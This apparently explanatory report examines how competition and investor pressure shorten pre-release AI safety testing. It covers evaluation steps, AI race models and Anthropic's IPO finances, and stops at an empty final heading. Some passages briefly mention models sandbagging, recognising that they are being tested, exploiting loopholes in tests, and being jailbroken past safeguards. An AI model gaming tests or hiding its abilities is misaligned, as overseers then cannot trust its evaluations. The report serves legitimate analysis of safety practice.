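# How competition and investor pressure shorten the testing of AI models, and what that does to risk assessment

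## What is tested before an AI model is released, and how long it takes

AI developers test their models for risks before releasing them. They do much of this testing themselves and leave part of it to external evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The tests check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for failure modes, which are specific ways a model goes wrong and the conditions that cause them. A test can take anywhere from days to months.

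A developer may have a model nearly ready but not fully tested when a rival might release a comparable one first. If the developer waits, it bears the cost of delay, which is the revenue, market position or funding it loses for each day that it releases later. If it releases, people start to use a model whose risks it has only partly measured. Some of those people work for adopters, organisations that use another company's model in their own products or work. How much the developer risks by releasing depends on which tests are unfinished and whether more time would have settled them.

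The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets out the order of steps in a full risk assessment. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives durations for the main kinds of test. The institute wrote it before taking its present name in February 2025, so the durations describe older practice, and some of the automated work has probably become faster since.

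### From a list of risks to a decision

Developers begin an assessment by choosing which risks to test for, and a risk they leave out gets no dedicated test, even if there is plenty of time. They make most of this choice in their safety frameworks, the written policies that list the risks and say what the developer will do if a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common entries, but the lists differ considerably. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation, while Cohere concentrates on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Signatories of the Code of Practice must consider four risks (mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and look for others. For each risk,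 they write scenarios of how harm could occur and set the level of ability at which a model would need stronger protection.

Automated capability tests come next. Testers give the model either a set of questions or a longer task and tools to complete it, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Software grades the results, often using a second language model that applies a marking scheme written by experts. Testers then compare the scores with those of humans and earlier models. The AI Security Institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from these scores alone, because the tests do not reflect real use and the grading contains errors.

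A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, more computing power or extra training. Testers often do it on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse. Under the Code of Practice, testers should match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, which is demanding because those people can keep trying for months after release. Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for the measurement. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and can change their behaviour. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates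 of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In red-teaming, experts in a field such as virology or computer security probe the model by hand. They may work through the defined steps of a crime, or start from an open goal ("make a lot of money") and see how far the model gets. They produce transcripts and may also find failures that nobody had thought to write an automated test for. However, their coverage is narrow. At the AI Security Institute, for example, red-teamers usually tested each scenario only once.

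Safeguard tests estimate how well a model's protections withstand attack. Testers need the filters, monitors and refusal training that the developer plans to use at release. They try to get past them, for instance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, signatories of the Code of Practice add protection and restart the assessment, and nobody can say in advance how many rounds this will take.

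Studies with human participants compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. The results show how much a model with a given benchmark score helps real users, so evaluators judge the cheaper tests against them.

External evaluators repeat some of this work and produce findings that do not depend on the developer's word. To do this, they need access to the model, information about it, and time. The access window, the period before release when they can use the model, has often been a week or less.

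All of this goes into a written assessment, much of which the developer publishes as a system card, its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers reach the conclusions by judgement rather than by adding up scores. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. At OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The final decision is therefore ordinarily made by people who are also responsible for the company's revenue.

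### Which steps have to wait

Most of the durations below come from the AI Security Institute. The figure for external evaluation comes from the Code of Practice, which describes it as suitable for most risks and methods. The last column is partly inferred from what each step needs.

| Step | Rough time | When it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks and thresholds | Varies; done in advance | Before the model exists |
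| Automated capability tests | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting | During training, then again on the final version |
| Elicitation | 1–2 weeks | Methods in advance; the final tuning needs the model itself |
| Expert red-teaming | Several weeks for a full exercise | Alongside other tests, on a late version |
| Tests of safeguards | 1–2 weeks, or several for a deep study | Once the safeguards exist, and again after each repair |
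| Studies with participants | Several weeks or more | Alongside other tests, but with a fixed length |
| External evaluation | At least 20 business days | Alongside internal tests, on a late version |
| Written assessment and decision | Perhaps a week, even for light tests | Drafted early; finished after the last result |

Much of this work can overlap, so the total can be shorter than the sum of these times, but the institute ran its tests in successive tiers. It began with light automated tests. Only a worrying or surprising score led to the standard tier, with tailored elicitation and some expert probing, and only worrying findings there or a large jump in ability led to full red-teaming and human studies. A model much like its predecessor could finish testing in a week or two. A model that triggered every tier would need a month or more, if "several weeks" means at least three. The models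 with the largest gains in ability therefore take the longest to assess, and they are presumably also the ones developers most want to sell.

Developers can save time by starting tests on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic describes checking 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance. The transcripts came from several versions of the model, two of them only partly trained. The AI Security Institute reviewed its experiments and wrote draft reports before it received a model, and it considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models.

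A checkpoint may differ from the version released, and the institute called it an open scientific question how similar the two must be. Charnock and colleagues see the same problem in long access windows, since a model can change significantly over 20 business days. Testing early leaves more time but gives less assurance that the results apply to the released model. Some tests therefore have to be repeated at the end, and not every safety framework specifies when. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer zero for evaluation frequency because its framework promised only to "typically repeat evaluations" as a model "nears or completes training".

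More money can shorten some of this testing. More computing power lets testers run a thousand automated tasks at once, and more staff can read more transcripts. Money does much less to speed up work in which each step depends on the last, such as attacking a safeguard, repairing it and attacking it again. It does almost nothing to shorten a test whose length depends on living cells and on how fast people learn.

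### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

The best public example of such a test is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without instruction in 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

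The trial found no significant difference on its main measure, completion of three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they finished about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74, a moderate reduction, to 2.62.

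A larger budget would have paid for more participants at the same time, and so a more precise estimate, but it would not have shortened the eight-week trial. To pass the cell-culture task, a participant had to grow human cells, divide them and grow them again, three times in a row, and beginners learn such work by failing at it. Only those who passed could go on to produce a harmless virus. The trial was also too small for the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They suggest larger pilots or longer trials for future studies.

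The group with AI got access to OpenAI's new GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so the treatment changed during the study. By the time the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, about six months after the last session, newer models were in use. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as an estimate of the worst that current models could do.

This was a research project on models already on the market, so no developer was delaying a release for it. The team presumably also knew the main result well before publication, so a developer that used the same design would wait eight weeks plus the time for recruitment, ethical approval and analysis, not eight months. Even eight weeks is long by the industry's standards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, six weeks after staff at large first got an early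 version of the model on 24 February. The card reports two trials with human participants, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario, but most published studies of this kind test planning on paper, and long laboratory trials are rare.

### What a short schedule can damage

A developer that shortens testing may find fewer failures. Charnock and colleagues judge that external evaluators given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. They rely on basic prompting and public benchmarks, and usually lack the time to design a new test or repeat one that broke. How quickly missed failures increase as testing shrinks depends mostly on how rare those failures are.

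Rushed testing can also mismeasure a model's abilities, even when testers miss no particular failure. Doing too little to draw out those abilities makes the model look weaker than it is, while repeating a test too few times can let a lucky result make it look more dangerous than it is. These errors need a different remedy from missed failures, because further attacks on a safeguard may expose more weaknesses in it but reveal little about whether a novice could use the model to carry out an experiment.

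Accurate test findings are much less useful if they arrive too late to change the decision to release a model. Anthropic says its findings on Claude Mythos Preview arrived in time. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work instead of releasing it generally.

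*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a way to show when testing falls behind development. For every new generation of model, each developer would publish how long it took to build and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. The paper calls the backlog "review debt", which grows when a developer trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has adequately assessed the important open questions about the last one. According to the paper, what matters is a rule, published in advance, for what must be complete before the next step, so that an unfinished review moves the release date. Review need not be faster than building. Without such a rule, the developer weighs each unfinished test against what it would lose by delaying, which depends heavily on what its rivals are about to do.

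## Why competition rewards an earlier release

A developer that shortens a test keeps the sales it wins by releasing earlier but bears only part of the damage if the model then fails. This can make firms rush even when they would all do better by testing fully.

### Two firms and a short test

Suppose two firms have comparable models nearly ready, and each must choose between a brief test and a full one. The market is worth 100. A firm that releases first takes 70 and leaves its rival 30, while firms that release together take 50 each. Each brief test carries a 10% chance of an incident that costs 80, perhaps because it drives customers away from AI products in general. The firms split that cost equally. A full test removes the risk. A brief test by either firm therefore costs each of them 4 on average (10% of 80, halved).

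| Expected payoff to one firm | Its rival tests fully | Its rival tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| It tests fully | 50 | 26 |
| It tests briefly | 66 | 42 |

A brief test earns the firm 66 instead of 50 if the rival tests fully, and 42 instead of 26 if the rival hurries. Hurrying is better in both cases, so both firms hurry and end up with 42 each, although they could have had 50. Neither firm has misjudged the risk or behaved irrationally. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says AI developers face a "collective action problem", a broader term for a situation in which all would gain from cooperating, in this case on safety, but each believes that it is better off not doing so.

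Releasing early can benefit a firm even if the advantage of being first is small. In the example, an early release gains a firm 20 at an expected cost of 4, and it would still be worthwhile if the early firm took only 55 of the 100. Making the firm bear the whole loss of 80 would raise its expected cost only to 8, which would not be enough to deter a release that gains it 20.

Suppose instead that a firm that causes an incident alone bears a loss of 250. With a 10% risk of an incident, a brief test then costs the firm 25 on average, which is more than the 20 it gains. Hurrying earns it 45 instead of 50 against a rival that tests fully, and 25 instead of 30 against a rival that hurries. Full testing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. At this level of risk, that is true whenever the firm's own loss exceeds 200.

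These sums don't include harm to people outside the two firms. That harm makes the outcome worse for society, but it changes what the firms do only if they have to pay for it.

### Racing to build the first AI

The best-known formal model of this trade-off comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

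A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, teams take full precautions.

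Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting μ to 1 in their formulas, so that a team could make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all precautions, gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
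|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility raises the risk everywhere in the table. Adding teams usually raises it too, because a team with many rivals is unlikely to win without cutting corners and so has little to lose by cutting them. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

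Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safer when the teams' capabilities are unknown than when they are all public, because no team then knows that it is in a close race. When capabilities are public, the leading team bases its precautions on the size of its lead over the second-place team. It can take full precautions if the lead is wide, but it takes almost none if the two are almost level.

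These percentages are not forecasts. The model puts capability and safety on one invented scale, each team chooses its safety once, and the winner gets everything. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. Many real failures would hurt the firm responsible more than its rivals, and in the two-firm example, a large enough extra loss to that firm reversed the choice.

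### Rivals that can watch each other

Firms in a real race can also change course when they see what a rival does. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask when two firms would stop without an agreement.

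In their model, each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. Advancing raises its own profit and lowers its rival's, but also adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If that risk is low compared with the extra profit, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it wants to stop only if its rival stops too.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends at the point where the percentage gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. The race still goes at least as far as a monopolist would have gone. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm gives too much weight to the possibility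 that its rival would not stop under any circumstances.

In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow firms to slow down, pause and start again. They add a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of institutions' preparedness and rises at a fixed pace slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Under "pacing", the leader waits for safety or for its rival to catch up. Of racing and pacing, only racing lasts at low risk, and only pacing lasts at high risk. In between, either can occur, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

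Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 20% a year when both race, and the firms advance half as fast when both pace themselves for safety. They then do better by pacing once the risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 10% a year.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm that speeds up in secret can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. When a firm can see that its rival has slowed down, it can slow down in return. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, but their result concerns knowledge of how close a rival is, which a team can use to work out how much safety it must give up. One inference, which is not a result of the paper, is that a long test conducted in secret could unsettle rivals, because they cannot tell careful testing from an attempt to build a lead.

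### Whether a worse disaster slows the race

In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, a high enough risk can make firms hold back. Tan (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He models two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, but if its system causes a catastrophe, both players suffer equally.

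A firm that risks a serious, irreversible mistake normally gains by waiting until it knows more. In Tan's model it does not, because a player that waits still suffers the catastrophe if its rival causes one. The loss from a catastrophe is part of the payoff from going first and from going second, so it cancels out when a player compares the two. A worse catastrophe therefore makes deployment less worthwhile but does not change when players deploy. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows with the size of the catastrophe.

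The result depends on whether one player's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. In the two-firm example it does, because each full test removes a separate risk, and a shared loss of more than 400 would stop both firms from hurrying. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate regardless, so in his model restraint does not reduce the risk. He contrasts this with a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

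The two-firm example probably fits an ordinary model release better than Tan's reasoning does. One developer's model can fail when its rival's does not, and a full test makes that developer's own failure less likely even if the rival hurries. Tan's reasoning becomes more relevant if developers believe that a single release could decide the contest and that someone else will make that release if they do not.

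In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that firms may race at an expected loss. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Reaching AGI has positive expected value for them when there are fewer than a critical number of firms. Above that number, they race even though the expected value is negative. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

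### More firms and a decisive prize

The same model supports the older result on the number of competitors. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives rises. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on this risk depends on the market. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore do not conclude that limiting computing power always makes the race safer.

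Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A developer that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value of all three.

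Gan asks how much a month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer accepted it. Under a common rule for the whole industry, lowering the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points would be enough, because that makes up for receiving the money later. A racing developer would require a reduction of about 8.3 points: the same 0.25 for the later money, another 0.5 because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and 7.5 because a month's delay worsens its odds of winning the prize.

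With these values, the racing developers get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under a common rule the period takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the model reproduced that speed, so neither figure is a finding. The model adds the estimate for the common rule, which is valid only if the inputs are. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any developer's capabilities or of catastrophe risk.

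The contest's share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule is also uncertain. It is about 91% if the contest is removed first, but only about 39% if each developer is first made to count all the hazard it adds. The two forces multiply each other, so neither percentage is the correct one. Their average is 65%, which falls to 44% if the starting risk is 25%.

With two developers instead of three, the period lasts about 28 months and carries a 53% risk, while with four or five it lasts under 15 months and carries an 81% risk. When Gan raises the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% for every developer, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%, partly because the developers respond by racing faster. A rule that improves tests but lets developers choose the release date might lose some of its benefit in the same way.

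### How long a lead lasts

All of these models assume that being first is worth a great deal. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has counted how often the lead changes on its capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. It found that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for external evaluation. Suppose a developer's model would lead for seven weeks if released now. If the developer waits four weeks for a test and its rival's release date stays the same, the model would lead for only three. If the rival's model were due within those four weeks, the developer's model might never lead. A developer seldom knows a rival's release date in advance, so it has to weigh that possibility whenever it considers a delay.

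This is an upper estimate of what a developer loses by waiting. Some of the four weeks can overlap with other work, for example if the developer tests an earlier checkpoint. A lead on an index is also different from a lead in sales, because customers who have built a product around one company's model are unlikely to switch every seven weeks, and a small difference in benchmark scores may not matter to them.

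Rapid changes of the lead may also reduce the reward for releasing early. A lead that lasts seven weeks is worth less than a permanent one, and a developer that falls behind can regain the lead with its next model. Armstrong and colleagues, like Tan, assume a single race with a decisive prize. The record so far looks more like a series of short races, in which a late release sets a developer back but does not decide the overall winner.

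The effect of a month's delay looks modest even under the assumptions Gan uses to generate a fast race. In his model, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If one of three otherwise equal developers arrives a month late, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%. That drop is far smaller than the 20 points of market share at stake in the two-firm example, but it can still cost the developer a lot of money if the prize is large enough, and each further month of delay adds to the loss.

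The most important missing number is therefore how much revenue a lead of a few weeks brings. Developers may know it from their own sales. They may also overestimate it, which would shorten testing just as much as if the estimate were correct. Investors can reinforce the overestimate if they treat a lead on benchmarks as a sign of future profits.

### When caution pays

Customers can change the outcome by preferring a well-tested model. In the two-firm example, hurrying no longer benefits a firm if customers value testing enough to leave the early firm with less than 54 of the 100. Felstead accepts that developers may have some profit motive for safety if the market demands it or if they fear costly regulation, but he thinks fierce competition can outweigh it. Customers also have to see the testing to reward it. They can read a system card, but the developer writes it, and outsiders would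 find it hard to notice that a week of red-teaming was missing.

Reputation discourages early release when people blame the firm that caused an incident. If they blame AI companies in general, the careful rival again shares the loss. Legal liability can make the responsible firm pay more than it would lose in the market, as the loss of 250 does in the example. But a firm may give less weight to a liability that it expects to avoid in court or that exceeds what it owns.

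Developers sometimes give up an early release despite competition, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This single case cannot show how often developers made the same choice because of a weaker warning or an unfinished test.

Developers have also said that a race could leave too little time for safety precautions. In its Charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI says it is concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The company commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow the advance of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

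Such statements can be read in more than one way. In the article by UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita says that a firm caught in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a rule that also bound its rivals, so calls for industry-wide rules need not be acts of public-minded restraint. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Either way, what executives say they would do if everyone slowed down is weak evidence of how they schedule tests when nobody does.

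The models cannot fill this gap because their most important quantities are assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that developers must give up speed to gain safety, and they choose the rate of that trade-off. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety progresses at a fixed pace regardless of what firms do, so they cannot gain more of it by testing longer. Gan excludes from developers' payoffs the revenue they earn from customers along the way, so customers cannot reward a reliable product. Most of the models also concern a catastrophe that ends the industry, whereas a shortened test would typically lead to a smaller failure that the developer survives and can partly repair.

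Even allowing for these objections, competition pushes a firm to shorten its test if an earlier release wins business, a shorter test adds risk, and the firm bears only a small part of that risk. The direction of this effect is the same in models with quite different assumptions, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many days of testing a developer gives up.

### What experts expect

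Surveys of experts show how seriously people who study AI take the problem, though they cannot supply that estimate either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which covers races between developers or states that make the release of unsafe and error-prone systems more likely.

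Competitive dynamics scored an average of 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. The experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) at 16.6%, with a 95% interval from 12.0% to 21.6%, assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before.

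With practical countermeasures in place, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%. Competitive dynamics was between 5% and 10%, so the experts apparently thought such measures would reduce it. Saeri and colleagues say that these numbers summarise belief and are not measured frequencies. The category also covers much more than hurried testing, including races between states, and it overlaps with other risks on the list. For example, if a company released a dangerous model too early, that could count under both competition and dangerous capabilities.

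The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and difficult to assess (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments may entrench a useless measure if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. A developer deciding whether to extend a test faces a similar choice, with added pressure from rivals.

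According to the same report, reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it. This is a judgement from the literature, not a measured trend in testing times. If it is right, a test of the same length now provides less assurance, and a developer that wants the same level as before has to wait longer or find better methods. Most of the measures companies use to manage these risks are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

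Bengio and colleagues also report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That may have been a sound decision if the safeguards were strong enough. But it means that companies do not always delay a release when a question about a model's abilities is unanswered, and that the risk assessment then depends partly on tests of the safeguards.

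## How investors' money adds to the pressure

Advanced AI models cost billions of dollars to build before they earn anything, and much of that money comes from investors who expect growth later. A late release delays that growth. Investors can therefore give a developer more reason to avoid delay, even if they never mention testing.

Developers raise this money in several ways. Venture capital is money that investors put into a young company in exchange for shares, hoping that a few large successes will pay for many failures. A convertible note is a loan that can later turn into shares. In a public offering, a company sells shares to the general public and lists them on a stock exchange.

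Anthropic has used all three. Before its public offering in November 2026, the largest on record, it had to publish a prospectus, which tells buyers about a company's finances and risks. On 26 October, it filed the first public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Later amendments added its third-quarter results and the size of its computing contracts.

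### From the share price to the release date

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar claims, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion. At that pace it would earn about $68 billion a year, so buyers paid roughly 22 times annual revenue. Revenue had just grown by 47% in one quarter, and the price makes sense only if buyers expect it to keep growing fast.

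By its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic had also signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The amount due before the end of 2030 averages about $105 billion a year, far more than the company's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives a slightly higher total of $900.9 billion, plus $150–175 billion in arrangements without fixed amounts.

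Anthropic cannot easily cancel most of this spending. Reuters, which saw an earlier confidential draft, reported that the company planned to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) recounts. The two totals are defined differently, so the 80% may not apply to the later one.

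Revenue is much less certain, because customers can change how much they use the models from month to month. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives a retention figure that implies existing customers recently spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. But that spending could fall if customers find a better model elsewhere, and Anthropic relies on a few customers and sales channels for much of its revenue.

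Computing contracts also affect release schedules. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and it warns that its margins may shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. A developer therefore has to choose how much computing to buy long before it knows how many rounds of testing a future model will need, and it still has to pay on time if the model is late.

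Buying too little computing is also expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than its multi-year deals. This spending was the main reason the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

Testing may have to compete with other work for computing capacity. Anthropic manages its computing as one pool for training, research and customers, and says customer demand exceeds what it can supply. Extra test runs would then take capacity from something else, although the company does not disclose how it divides the pool.

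The listing gives staff and early investors another reason to care about when models are released. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell all their shares, and the founders and largest holders up to 365 days. A successful release shortly before those dates would be worth more to them than the same release shortly after, though holders can sell about 3.6 billion shares earlier. This is an inference from the offering's terms, and there is no sign that Anthropic has scheduled a model release around those dates.

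### What a four-week delay might cost

Suppose Anthropic holds back a new model for four weeks of testing. Its older models keep earning about $5.2 billion every four weeks, as they did in the third quarter, and no customers leave during the wait. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10% from its first day, the delay costs the company about $516 million in sales.

A delay would cost Anthropic less in profit than in revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that serves customers, partners' fees and marketing. If it could avoid all those costs during the delay, it would lose about $340 million in profit. But 15 cents of each dollar goes to that computing, and Anthropic has committed to pay for much of it anyway. If it saved none of the 15 cents, it would lose about $420 million,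 nearly a quarter more.

Delaying the model costs Anthropic the extra revenue that could have helped pay its computing bill. The full bill, about $5.4 billion every four weeks at the rate due over the next twelve months, isn't a cost of the delay, because Anthropic owes it whether or not it releases the model.

The answer changes a lot with what else the delay is assumed to do:

| Effect of the four-week delay | Further assumption | Approximate cost |
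|---|---|---|
| Postpones the 10% rise in revenue | No customer leaves | $0.42 billion |
| Also sends some customers to a rival | They account for 1% of revenue and stay away for a year | $0.97 billion |
| Interrupts all growth for four weeks | Revenue would otherwise have grown by another 47% in the next quarter | $2.2 billion in that quarter |
| Postpones all future profits by four weeks | Investors require a return of 10% a year on a value of $1.5 trillion | $11 billion of market value |

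The first three rows assume that Anthropic loses 81 cents of profit for each dollar of lost revenue. The 10% and 1% figures are invented, and nobody outside the company can check them. Customers who leave for good matter more than the four-week delay itself, so a developer would worry most about a delay when a rival is about to release.

The shortage of computing could make the true cost of delaying a release lower. If customers already want more than Anthropic can supply, its older models can fill the same machines while the new one waits, and the company loses only the extra money the new model would have earned. But a more efficient model would let the same machines serve more people. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and a company short of machines gives up a lot by holding back a model like that.

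A loss of $420 million is about 0.3% of the $131.8 billion that Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so the company could afford many such delays. The $11 billion in the last row is 26 times as large, but it assumes that all the company's future earnings are delayed, which one late model would rarely cause. Shareholders might still react as though all those earnings were delayed if they took the late model as a sign that the company was falling behind.

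### Why a company that may fail discounts a disaster

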